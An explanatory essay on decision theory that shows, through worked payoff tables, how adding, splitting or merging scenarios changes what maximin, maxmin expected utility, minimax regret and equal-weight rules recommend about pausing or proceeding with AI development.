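# How the choice of scenarios decides what worst-case rules say about pausing or proceeding with AI

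## Worst-case rules and the table of scenarios they need

Worst-case decision rules rank actions by how badly each could turn out. Statisticians and economists have developed them since the 1930s for problems where nobody knows how likely each outcome is, and people now also use them to argue about whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence. They are appealing there because they don't require estimating any odds. If one policy might end in human extinction and the other cannot, a person can choose between them by comparing only their worst outcomes. But the comparison covers only the outcomes somebody has listed, and people have to decide what to list without help from the rules.

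### Actions, scenarios and outcomes

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, represents a decision as a table. Each row is an action the decision-maker could take. Each column is a scenario, a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control (decision theorists call these states). Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one scenario.

The statistician L. J. Savage made this format standard. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) introduces it with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer means having to wash it in either case, but guarantees at least a five-egg omelet.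 Savage treats an action as simply a list of outcomes like these, one per scenario.

A cook may not know whether one bad egg would spoil a whole omelet. Savage handles this by adding columns to the table. The egg is either good or bad, and a bad egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four scenarios. Uncertainty about what an action would do then becomes uncertainty about which scenario holds. A row can stand for a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. "Pause AI development" is such a plan, because it includes whatever developers do once the pause ends.

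The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while home is worth 100 regardless. The traditional rule is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of its scenario and adding up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, u(a,s)$$

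Here $p(s)$ is the probability of scenario $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ in that scenario. At even odds, taking the boat scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats staying at home. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy falls to 40 percent, its score drops to 92 and staying at home wins. The decision depends on a probability that the would-be sailor may have no good way to estimate.

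### When nobody knows the probabilities

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest. An insurer can measure probabilities by counting how often each result occurs in a large group of similar cases. Knight's uncertain cases usually have no such group, because each situation is nearly unique. Economists still use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where probabilities are unknown. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat "ambiguity" and "deep uncertainty" as synonyms for it.

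Advanced AI fits Knight's description well, since there are no records of earlier civilizations that built machines more capable than themselves. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that regulators of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) face both Knightian uncertainty and the further problem that nobody has yet conceived of some of the events that matter.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at prediction) put it at 70 percent. Those estimates are fairly close, but the event is far less severe than extinction. For extinction and outcomes close to it, the median answers of different groups range from below 1 percent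 to about 25 percent, and the groups were not all answering the same question.

Knight did not think his distinction should change how anyone acts in a single case. He wrote that a person facing one turns an opinion into a rough probability anyway, and then regards it like any other. A defender of expected utility can likewise say today that the person should write down a best guess and calculate. That seems reasonable for a private choice about a boat. It is less satisfactory when a government chooses on behalf of people whose best guesses differ by a factor of fifty, because picking one of the guesses may amount to picking the policy. Worst-case rules appeal to decision-makers in that position because they can act without first settling whose probability is right.

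### Maximin

Maximin is the simplest of these rules and uses no probabilities at all. For each action, find the worst outcome in its row. Then choose the action whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{s}\ u(a,s)$$

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who stated it in terms of losses, so it is also called minimax. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald thought the rule generally reasonable when a prior distribution (a probability for every scenario, fixed before any data come in) does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

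In Thoma's example, maximin favors staying at home because the worst outcome there is worth 100, while the worst outcome with the boat is worth 20. The choice would be the same if a year on a sound boat were worth a million.

In the AI case, the decision-maker can either proceed with development or pause it. Let 0 stand for human extinction and 100 for the best outcome in the table. In scenario 1, AI stays under human control. In scenario 2, AI built now escapes control. Which scenario holds depends on the technology, not on the decision-maker's action. A pause means that nobody builds AI now, but it doesn't change how AI built now would behave.

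| | Scenario 1: AI stays under control | Scenario 2: AI built now escapes control | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The values are invented but not arbitrary. In scenario 1, pausing lowers the value by 40 points, which could represent medicines and wealth that arrive late or never. In scenario 2, pausing prevents extinction but leaves the world somewhat worse off than pausing does in scenario 1, because AI is harder to make safe.

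Neither action does better in both columns. If one did, no special rule would be needed, because, as Dominitz and Manski observe, almost all researchers agree on discarding an action if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in some. Once such actions are discarded, they add, there is no single best way to choose among the rest, only reasonable ways. Maximin is one of these, and here it favours the pause, whose worst outcome is 50, compared with 0 for proceeding.

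Under expected utility, the answer depends on how likely escape is. If $p$ is the probability of scenario 2, proceeding scores $100(1-p)$ and pausing scores $60 - 10p$. The two are equal at $p = 4/9$, or about 44 percent. Someone who puts the chance of escape at 10 percent should proceed, by 90 to 59, and someone who puts it at 50 percent should pause, by 55 to 50.

Under maximin, pausing is the better choice in both cases. This holds even if the chance of escape is one in a million, as long as scenario 2 stays in the table. People who distrust all the estimates may count this in the rule's favour. Others find it absurd that a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. Either way, the decision to include a scenario replaces the probability weighting used in expected utility, so a scenario counts fully or not at all.

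### Maxmin expected utility

A less drastic rule uses probabilities but allows more than one set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate it with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within each urn, yet they prefer betting on urn A to urn B. No single probability fits this pattern, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies a chance of one half for each, the same as in urn A.

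The explanation they adopt is that people have too little information about urn B to form one probability, so they entertain a whole set and judge each bet by the least favourable member. If any mixture of balls is possible, a bet on black in urn B has an expected payoff of zero at worst, and so does a bet on red. A bet on urn A is worth $50 come what may. The general rule is maxmin expected utility. Choose the action whose lowest expected value, across a set $C$ of admitted probability distributions, is highest:

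$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p \in C}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\, u(a,s)$$

The rule's published foundation is a theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper, *Maxmin expected utility*. It shows that a person's preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three are routine, such as preferring an action that does better in every scenario. The fourth is that mixing two actions with the same certain outcome never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, is a taste for hedging, meaning that someone indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either alone. If someone's preferences meet these conditions and they are not indifferent among all actions, only one closed and convex set $C$ (roughly, a set without gaps) fits those preferences.

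This consistency theorem takes the list of scenarios as given and recovers $C$ from the preferences a person already has. It doesn't determine which distributions should be in $C$.

In the AI table, the rule's verdict depends on which probabilities of escape the decision-maker admits. If these run from 1 to 25 percent, both actions do worst at 25 percent, where proceeding scores 75 and pausing 57.5, so the rule favours proceeding. If the range extends to 60 percent, the lowest scores are 40 for proceeding and 54 for pausing, so the rule favours pausing. With a range from 0 to 100 percent, the lowest scores are 0 and 50, the same as under maximin. Because both actions always do worst at the upper end of the range, only the highest admitted probability matters, and the rule favours pausing when it exceeds 4/9. Admitting a single pessimistic forecaster could raise it above that threshold, so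 a rule that seemed to set aside disputes about probabilities still leaves people to dispute whose forecasts to admit.

Researchers already apply worst-case rules to the speed of AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares ways of dividing the most powerful computing resources between uses such as capability research and safety research. Its scenarios describe different ways the technology might behave, and it assigns them no probabilities. It selects the division by minimax regret, a relative of maximin that compares each action with the best one available in each scenario.

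### Narrow and wide framing

In both scenarios in the AI table, nothing except AI can go badly wrong, with or without a pause. This is a narrow framing, a comparison in which AI is the only source of catastrophe. A wide framing includes every serious danger to civilization, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Published arguments often have the narrow shape of the two-scenario table, in which one mistake is fatal and the other does much less harm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine the treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They set out the consequences of each possible mistake. If states wrongly refuse to sign and carry on, humanity goes extinct. If they wrongly halt, they forgo economic,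 military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty.

Barrett and colleagues then criticize the frame for leaving out catastrophes that arise through weaker AI systems, for instance from human malice or the erosion of institutions, and for omitting new training methods that might produce safer AI. These are fair complaints, but the frame would still be narrow with these additions, because the further catastrophes they name also arise through AI and don't include, for example, a natural pandemic.

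Savage distinguished a grand world, the full decision problem with everything that matters to the decision-maker specified, from a small world, a simplified problem that leaves most of that out. The AI table is a very small world because it has only two columns.

The two-scenario table also assumes that the pause binds every developer. If it bound only some of them, the table would need more columns for what the others do in the meantime, and the value of 50 in scenario 2 could no longer be relied on. Whether states would accept a binding pause is a separate question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models it as a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard, and finds that a mutual pause can hold more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps. The table takes the states' agreement for granted and compares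 only the value of stopping with the value of going on.

Even so, maximin's verdict depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without scenario 2, proceeding wins by 100 to 60 under maximin or any other sensible rule. Without scenario 1, pausing wins by 50 to 0. Dominitz and Manski note that even with the actions, values and rule held fixed, the choice "can vary markedly with the specified state space", their term for the list of scenarios. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls this list subjective, an expression of what the planner believes could happen. He knows of no place where Wald, who founded the method, explained how a planner should specify it in practice. Maximin favoured pausing in a table that someone had chosen to limit to two scenarios.

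## How adding one scenario changes the recommendation

A critic of the pause might object that AI is not the only thing that could kill everyone, and add a third scenario. In it, AI would stay under control, but somebody releases an engineered pandemic that only advanced AI could stop. If development proceeds, the world survives the pandemic with some losses, and the value is 90. If development pauses, the pandemic kills everyone, and the value is 0.

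Adding the third scenario lowers the worst outcome of pausing from 50 to 0, which is also the worst outcome of proceeding. Maximin, which ranked pausing higher with two scenarios, now ranks the two options equally.

Both ideas behind scenario 3 appear in the literature on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses, as an objection to its own case, the view that a superintelligence with the right goals could solve humanity's other problems. Scenario 3 makes the much stronger assumption that *only* AI could stop the pandemic, though vaccines and quarantines might work too. But under maximin it doesn't matter how far-fetched the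 scenario is or how long the pause lasts. A longer pause does mean more exposure to any danger that persists during it, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this added exposure in its model of AI pacing.

### Small differences in severity

When the two worst outcomes are equally bad, a small change in the severity of either one determines which option maximin favours. If an escaped AI leaves a few survivors, in a world worth 10, the worst outcome is 10 for proceeding and still 0 for pausing, so maximin favours proceeding. If instead the AI kills everyone and the pandemic leaves the few survivors, the worst outcome is 0 for proceeding and 10 for pausing, so maximin favours pausing.

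So the choice between building a technology and stopping it depends on whether a machine takeover or a plague would leave more people alive. I doubt anyone could estimate that. Raising the value of pausing in scenario 1 from 60 to 99 would not change the recommendation in either case, even though pausing would then lose almost nothing if AI is safe.

Even an equal benefit to both policies can break the tie. If proceeding and pausing were each worth 10 points more in scenario 2, the worst outcome of proceeding would rise to 10, but the worst outcome of pausing would stay at 0 because of the pandemic. Maximin would then favour proceeding. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2010), maximin (Wald's rule) violates bonus invariance, the condition that adding the same amount to every entry in a column should not change the recommended action.

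### A catastrophe that neither policy prevents

Scenario 4 is a catastrophe that happens whatever anyone decides about AI, such as a nuclear war that starts before AI could make any difference and leaves nobody alive. Both policies are worth 0 in this scenario.

| | Scenario 1: AI stays under control | Scenario 2: AI built now escapes control | Scenario 3: pandemic that only AI would stop | Scenario 4: catastrophe that neither policy prevents | Worst of 1–2 | Worst of 1–3 | Worst of 1–4 |
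|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Adding scenario 4 restores the tie between pausing and proceeding in both of the cases with survivors. The worst outcome of proceeding drops back to 0 in the case where the escaped AI left a world worth 10, and the worst outcome of pausing drops back to 0 in the case where the pandemic did. The rule then no longer recommends either option, so there is no need to settle which disaster is worse.

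Once scenario 4 is in the table, every possible policy has a worst outcome of 0. A bungled pause, worth 30, 20, 0 and 0 in the four scenarios, therefore ties with the competent one. A decision-maker can discard the bungled pause beforehand because it never beats the competent one, but that doesn't help decide whether to pause or proceed.

A disaster that nobody can influence seemingly shouldn't affect a choice between policies. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, formalized this idea as the condition that adding scenarios in which all the available actions are equivalent should not change which action is best. Maximin fails this condition, as the table shows. Expected utility meets it as long as the new scenario takes probability from the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. If scenario 4 gets a 20 percent chance, for example,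 the expected values of both policies shrink by a fifth and their order stays the same. Leximin, which refines maximin by breaking ties on the next-worst outcomes, also meets the condition.

Minimax regret recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the shortfall from the best result achievable in the same scenario, so an unavoidable catastrophe produces none. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two agree only in special cases. In the two-scenario table, the largest regret is 50 for proceeding and 40 for pausing, so the rule favours pausing. Adding scenario 3 raises the figure for pausing to 90, which switches the recommendation to proceeding, and adding scenario 4 changes neither the figures nor the recommendation.

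Adding an irrelevant option can change the recommendation of a rule based on regret. Suppose someone proposes a third policy worth 95 in scenario 2 and 0 in the other three. Its largest regret is 100, so the rule would never select it. But it raises the best achievable result in scenario 2 to 95, which raises the largest regret of proceeding to 95 as well. The largest regret of pausing is still 90, so pausing becomes the recommendation. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, observe that this weakness gives people opportunities to game the process.

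### Why adding a scenario has this effect

Under maximin, adding a scenario can lower an action's worst outcome or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The new scenario adds one number to each action's row, and that number becomes the row's minimum only if it is smaller than all the others.

Say that maximin favours action $F$ over its rival $R$, so that their worst outcomes satisfy $m_F > m_R$. In the new scenario they are worth $v_F$ and $v_R$. The ranking reverses exactly when

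$$v_F < \min(m_R,\; v_R)$$

The recommendation switches to the rival action if the favoured action's outcome in the new scenario, $v_F$, is worse than both the rival's outcome there and the rival's previous worst outcome. If $v_F$ equals the worse of those two rival outcomes, the actions tie. Otherwise, the recommendation stands.

The condition explains why the critic of the pause got only a tie between pausing and proceeding. Proceeding already had a worst outcome of 0 in the two-scenario table, and 0 is the bottom of the scale. No added scenario can give the pause a lower worst outcome unless something counts as worse than extinction. To make maximin favour proceeding, the critic must also argue that an escaped AI would not kill everyone.

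Which scenario seems like the extra one also depends on the starting point. Someone who began with scenarios 1 and 3, thinking mainly about pandemics, would have found that maximin favours proceeding by 90 to 0, and would see escaping AI as the added scenario that makes the result unclear.

Because maximin uses no probabilities, calling the pandemic unlikely doesn't answer the critic. The only effective reply is that the scenario doesn't belong in the table. The critic can then ask why scenario 2 belongs there, and an argument about how likely the scenarios are becomes one about which to include. Anderson and Zachary make the same complaint about minimax rules in planning, saying that the rules remove the need for probabilities that may look arbitrary but often replace them with a similarly arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios.

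### Splitting one scenario into two

People can divide the same possibilities into more or fewer scenarios. Scenario 1 covers worlds where an American company builds safe AI first and worlds where a Chinese company does. Suppose someone gives each kind of world its own column, with 100 for proceeding and 60 for pausing in both. Maximin's recommendation stays the same, because repeating a number in a row doesn't change the row's minimum.

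Splitting does affect the rule that weights every listed scenario equally, which statisticians call the principle of insufficient reason or the Laplace rule. In the two-scenario table, proceeding averages 50 and pausing 55. After the split, the averages are about 67 and 57, so the recommendation changes from pausing to proceeding without any new information. Splitting can also change the recommendation from proceeding to pausing. With all four scenarios, equal weights favour proceeding by 47.5 to 27.5. If scenario 2 is split into three ways for AI to escape control, each with the same values, they favour pausing by 35 to about 32.

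The mathematician John Milnor made this difference precise by examining decision rules through axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. He did this in *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), a study for the RAND Corporation that he published in 1954. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) lists the seven axioms he used for maximin, the only rule that meets them all. The table adds column linearity, Milnor's name for bonus invariance.

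| Axiom | What it requires | Maximin | Equal weights | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all actions, without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels of actions and scenarios don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | An action that is better in every scenario ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as values approach a limit holds at the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
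| Convexity | Randomizing between two equally good actions is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | A new action doesn't change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column duplication | Repeating a scenario changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Column linearity | The same bonus for every action in one scenario changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

Each rule fails exactly one test. No other rule passes all eight, because Milnor also proved that only equal weighting satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity together, and equal weighting fails column duplication. A defender of maximin accepts that adding the same bonus to every option in one scenario can change the decision, and in return gets a rule that is unaffected by splitting a scenario.

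The seemingly harmless assumption of column duplication is much of the reason that everything except the worst outcome gets excluded. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. If one policy is worth 0 and 90 in two scenarios and another is worth 90 and 0, they rank equal by symmetry. Splitting the second scenario into two identical ones makes the policies worth (0, 90, 90) and (90, 0, 0), and by column duplication they still rank equal. A policy with two good results and one terrible one is therefore no better than a policy with one good result and two terrible ones. Any policy worth 0, something in between, and 90 falls between these two and must rank level with them, so only the best and worst outcomes can affect the ranking.

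Convexity then makes the best outcome irrelevant to the ranking, in a step of Milnor's proof that Maskin reproduces. The policies (0, 0, 90) and (0, 90, 0) rank equal by symmetry. An even mixture of them is worth (0, 45, 45), and by convexity it is at least as good as either. So cutting the best outcome from 90 to 45 does not make a policy worse. Repeating the step cuts it to 22.5 and then toward 0, and by continuity a policy worth 0 in every scenario is as good as the one that might have reached 90.

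That conclusion is hard to accept, which suggests that column duplication is too strong a condition. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that sensitivity to splitting is not enough reason to reject equal weights. His theorem uses a stronger domination condition, under which an action must rank higher than another if it is never worse and is better in at least one scenario. No rule can combine this condition with column duplication, row adjunction, a mild form of symmetry, and transitive rankings. Maximin avoids the contradiction only by violating the stronger domination condition, which is why it ranked the bungled pause level with the competent one. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, keep rankings insensitive to how scenarios are described and instead give up transitive indifference, so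 A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C.

Gustafsson considers a principled way to count scenarios, which is to separate two of them only if some possible action would have different outcomes in each. He expects this would greatly increase the number of scenarios. For example, the American and Chinese versions of scenario 1 would probably count separately, since a policy aimed at one country would probably have different outcomes in each.

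Puppe and Schlag found that the axioms for maximin single it out only if the ranges of possible outcomes overlap across scenarios. If every possible outcome in some scenarios is worse than every possible outcome in the others, a rule that ignores the bad scenarios can satisfy the same axioms. This could justify ignoring a scenario in which catastrophe is unavoidable and worse than anything that could happen in the other scenarios. It doesn't justify ignoring scenario 4, because extinction is also possible in scenarios 2 and 3.

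Splitting a scenario is guaranteed to leave maximin's recommendation unchanged only if the new scenarios are exact duplicates. A value of 10 for a pandemic with a few survivors probably summarizes many possible pandemics, some of which leave no survivors. Giving those their own column adds a scenario worth 0, which lowers the minimum. Describing scenarios in more detail can therefore erase the small differences in severity that broke the tie.

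### Adding a probability distribution

Maxmin expected utility has a similar problem, with probability distributions in place of scenarios. Suppose a government consults four forecasters and adds their distributions to its set one at a time. The last two columns show the expected value of each policy.

| Forecaster | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Proceed | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
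| A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90 | 59 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 55 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 87 | 41 |
| D | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25 | 27.5 |

With only forecasters A and B included, the lowest expected value is 50 for proceeding and 55 for pausing, so the rule recommends pausing. Adding C, who takes pandemics seriously, lowers the value for pausing to 41, and the rule recommends proceeding. Forecaster D agrees with B about the relative odds of scenarios 1 and 2 but gives an even chance to a catastrophe that neither policy prevents. Adding D as well lowers the values to 25 for proceeding and 27.5 for pausing, so the rule recommends pausing again.

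The pause has the higher expected utility under both B and D, and for the same reason. But D is also pessimistic about something nobody can change, which lowers its expected values enough to make it the worst case for both policies. The recommendation therefore depends on D's assumptions about AI and no longer on C's assumptions about pandemics.

Minimizing over a larger set of distributions can only lower the value or leave it unchanged. *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (2022) uses this fact in a model of saving. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) proves that enlarging the set makes a decision-maker more averse to ambiguity, which roughly means more willing to choose an action whose odds are known. Neither proceeding nor pausing has known odds, so this result doesn't show which of them a larger set favors.

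Adding a fifth forecaster halfway between A and B, like duplicating a scenario, wouldn't change the recommendation. The new forecaster's expected values would be 70 and 57, which lie between A's and B's and so can't be the lowest. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) proves a general version of this result for a financial problem, where adding any mixture of distributions already in the set leaves the solution unchanged.

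Unlike maximin, this rule takes probability into account. If C kept the chance of escape at 10 percent but put the chance of a pandemic at 5 percent instead of 30, the expected value of pausing would be 56 and admitting C would change nothing. C overturns the recommendation that A and B produce only if it puts the chance of a pandemic above 15 percent. This protection weakens as the set of distributions grows. If a government admits every possible distribution, the rule becomes equivalent to maximin, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) shows for complete ignorance, and the four scenarios tie again.

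### Tests in water and airport planning

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of scenarios matters, using a standard model of a town that releases phosphorus into a lake. They scored 4,611 pollution plans over sets of 20 to 100 scenarios, drawn in three ways, with rules that included maximin, minimax regret and equal weights. Changing how the scenarios were drawn often changed the scores by more than 10 percent, but for most rules it barely changed the ranking of the plans.

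McPhail and colleagues caution that their lake results are likely to be specific to that case. All their scenarios came from the same ranges of five uncertain quantities, such as how fast the lake clears itself of pollution, and none introduced a new kind of danger, as scenario 3 does. Other planning problems have proved more sensitive to the choice of scenarios. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios* (Geressu, Siderius and colleagues, 2022) found important differences between the water plans that performed best under different groups of climate scenarios. McPhail and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range. The AI table resembles the airport study more than the lake study, because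 adding the pandemic widens the range of dangers being compared.

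## Savage's small worlds and the safe-looking option

Even with four columns, the AI table leaves out nearly everything that could happen after a decision to pause or proceed. Savage knew his own tables had this defect. Under his theory, taken to its limit, each person makes a single decision about how to live from now on, with a response ready for every contingency. Savage named this demand after the proverb "look before you leap" and called it "preposterous if carried to extremes", since it is beyond human ability even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

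Savage's solution was to let people reduce a problem to a small world that they can think through, and apply the principle there. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting one, though the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have since proposed conditions that an adequate small world should meet. Savage suspected that the choice comes down to judgment and experience, and he took some comfort in how often people agree on it in practice, but they don't agree on it for AI.

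### Jones and the car

Savage's example is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Each option is a gamble on how the rest of his life goes, although the simplest analysis treats all three as sure things. The convertible is fragile, and it suits Jones only if he gets the long vacation he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. After buying either car, he would wish he had the money if someone in his family fell ill, but he would be glad he had spent it if prices rose steeply.

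Savage then offers Jones lottery tickets that could win him the sedan, the convertible, the thousand dollars or nothing. Savage points out that none of these outcomes is a sure consequence either, not even "nothing", because a losing ticket leaves Jones in the status quo, where illness and inflation are as possible as before. In Savage's terms, a consequence in a small world is an action in the grand world, because its value still depends on scenarios that the small world's table doesn't separate.

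A person can shrink a table by merging scenarios into a single column, ignoring the differences between them, or by dropping a scenario. Savage meant small worlds to come from merging, and thought that dropping a scenario might be useful when a person regards it as virtually impossible. Few people regard every catastrophe unrelated to AI as virtually impossible. So if the two-scenario AI table is a small world in Savage's sense, both of its columns still include pandemics and nuclear wars. The value of 60 for pausing in scenario 1 then has to cover every way a pause could go while AI remains controllable, including those that end in a pandemic.

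### Did Savage confine his theory to small worlds?

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as restricting his whole theory to small worlds and thinking it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else. Savage used those words about trying to plan an entire life in advance, so applying them to the theory is Binmore's inference.

A serious argument supports the inference. Savage's axioms require a person's decisions to be consistent with each other, but they don't require the person's beliefs to be accurate. Binmore argues that to reach consistency, a person has to imagine each piece of information that might arrive, ask what they would believe after receiving it, and adjust the answers until no contradictions remain. Savage did something like this in Paris, where he revised his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais after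 learning that they were inconsistent. The procedure works only if the person can survey all the possibilities beforehand, so it fails where unawareness is a problem, because some possibilities haven't occurred to them.

This reading is also a problem for maxmin expected utility. Binmore observes that theories with several probability distributions rarely mention Savage's restriction. He argues that someone who can't finish removing the contradictions from their beliefs has no reason to end up with anything as tidy as a set of distributions. If he is right, a government that collects distributions about AI from four forecasters assumes that each of them has removed all the contradictions from their beliefs, which may be impossible.

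Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, reads Savage differently. On her reading, his method for large problems was to break them into smaller ones. For example, a government deciding how much to spend on climate change over twenty years would model only the period it has enough information about, and solve that smaller problem. A small world is adequate to the extent that its answer matches the best decision in the grand world. Drechsler herself thinks that some decisions involve kinds of uncertainty that no small world can represent.

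Other writers doubt that the grand world can serve as a standard. Drechsler reports that the statistician Glenn Shafer called it "an outrageous fiction". In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argues that people construct small worlds instead of finding them. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and a different argument is sometimes more convincing. Gyntelberg and Hansen, in *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (2004), keep axioms like Savage's within each small world and add others to connect them. In their later version, *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (2009), events within one small world involve only risk, and uncertainty arises when someone compares events across different small worlds. Weighing the danger of an escaped AI against that of a plague looks like such a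 comparison. Bloch, in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large Worlds" by Ken Binmore* (2007), complains that Savage's distinction between small and large worlds is hardly formal or precise.

Savage's text fits Drechsler's reading better. Savage wrote that any claim to realism in his book rests on the idea that ordinary decisions reproduce the grand one in miniature, and he spent most of a section working out when they do. But he conceded that his condition for a good miniature seems impossible to verify without taking the grand world much too seriously. People can still do a partial check by separating some of the scenarios grouped in one column of a small table and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Whether it does depends heavily on the decision rule.

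### Why expected utility survives a coarse table

Expected utility passes this check because an average of averages, correctly weighted, is the overall average. Suppose that a group $B$ of scenarios becomes one column. The value of action $a$ in that column should be its average over the group, weighted by how likely each scenario is if one of the group holds:

$$\bar u(a,B) = \sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid B)\, u(a,s)$$

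Multiplying each weight $p(s \mid B)$ by the probability of the group gives $p(s)$, so the total is the same as in the detailed table. This property is called partition invariance.

Forecaster C gave scenario 1 a 60 percent chance, escaped AI 10 percent, and the pandemic that only AI would stop 30 percent. Merging scenarios 1 and 3 into a single column, "AI stays under control", gives that column a 90 percent chance. Within it, scenario 1 is twice as likely as the pandemic, so pausing is worth two-thirds of 60 plus one-third of 0, or 40. Proceeding is worth about 96.7. With the escape column unchanged, pausing scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41 and proceeding scores 87, the same as with the scenarios separate. Under expected utility, using fewer columns does no harm as long as the merged column lists pausing at 40 rather than at its scenario 1 value of 60.

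The averages must be right for each column. Suppose sunny and rainy years are equally likely, and the convertible adds 3 points to Jones's life in a sunny year and 1 in a rainy one. A ticket that wins the car in a sunny year is worth 1.5 points to him, and one that wins it in a rainy year is worth 0.5. An observer who assumes that a car is worth the same in any weather would conclude that Jones thinks sun is three times as likely as rain. Savage uses the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that meets all his axioms but produces wrong probabilities like these. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but found the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". An ordinary lottery avoids the problem because the ticket numbers don't affect what a car is worth, whereas the value of a pause depends on whether AI would escape control.

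*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) likewise warns that Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility when a model includes every uncertainty, but don't by themselves make it the best policy in a small world. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports the philosopher Jim Joyce's argument that David Lewis's formulation of causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about, doesn't apply to small-world decisions. The paper proposes a variant that would.

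### Risk-weighted expected utility

Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes fare worse. Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) shows this for risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to allow caution that expected utility forbids. The standard example is Allais's puzzle, which offers a choice between gambles A and B and another between C and D.

| Gamble | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
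|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Most people prefer A to B because A is certain, and many of them also prefer C to D. Someone who maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences. If $0 has a value of zero, A beats B only if 11 percent of the value of $1 million is more than 10 percent of the value of $5 million, and C beats D only if the first amount is less than the second.

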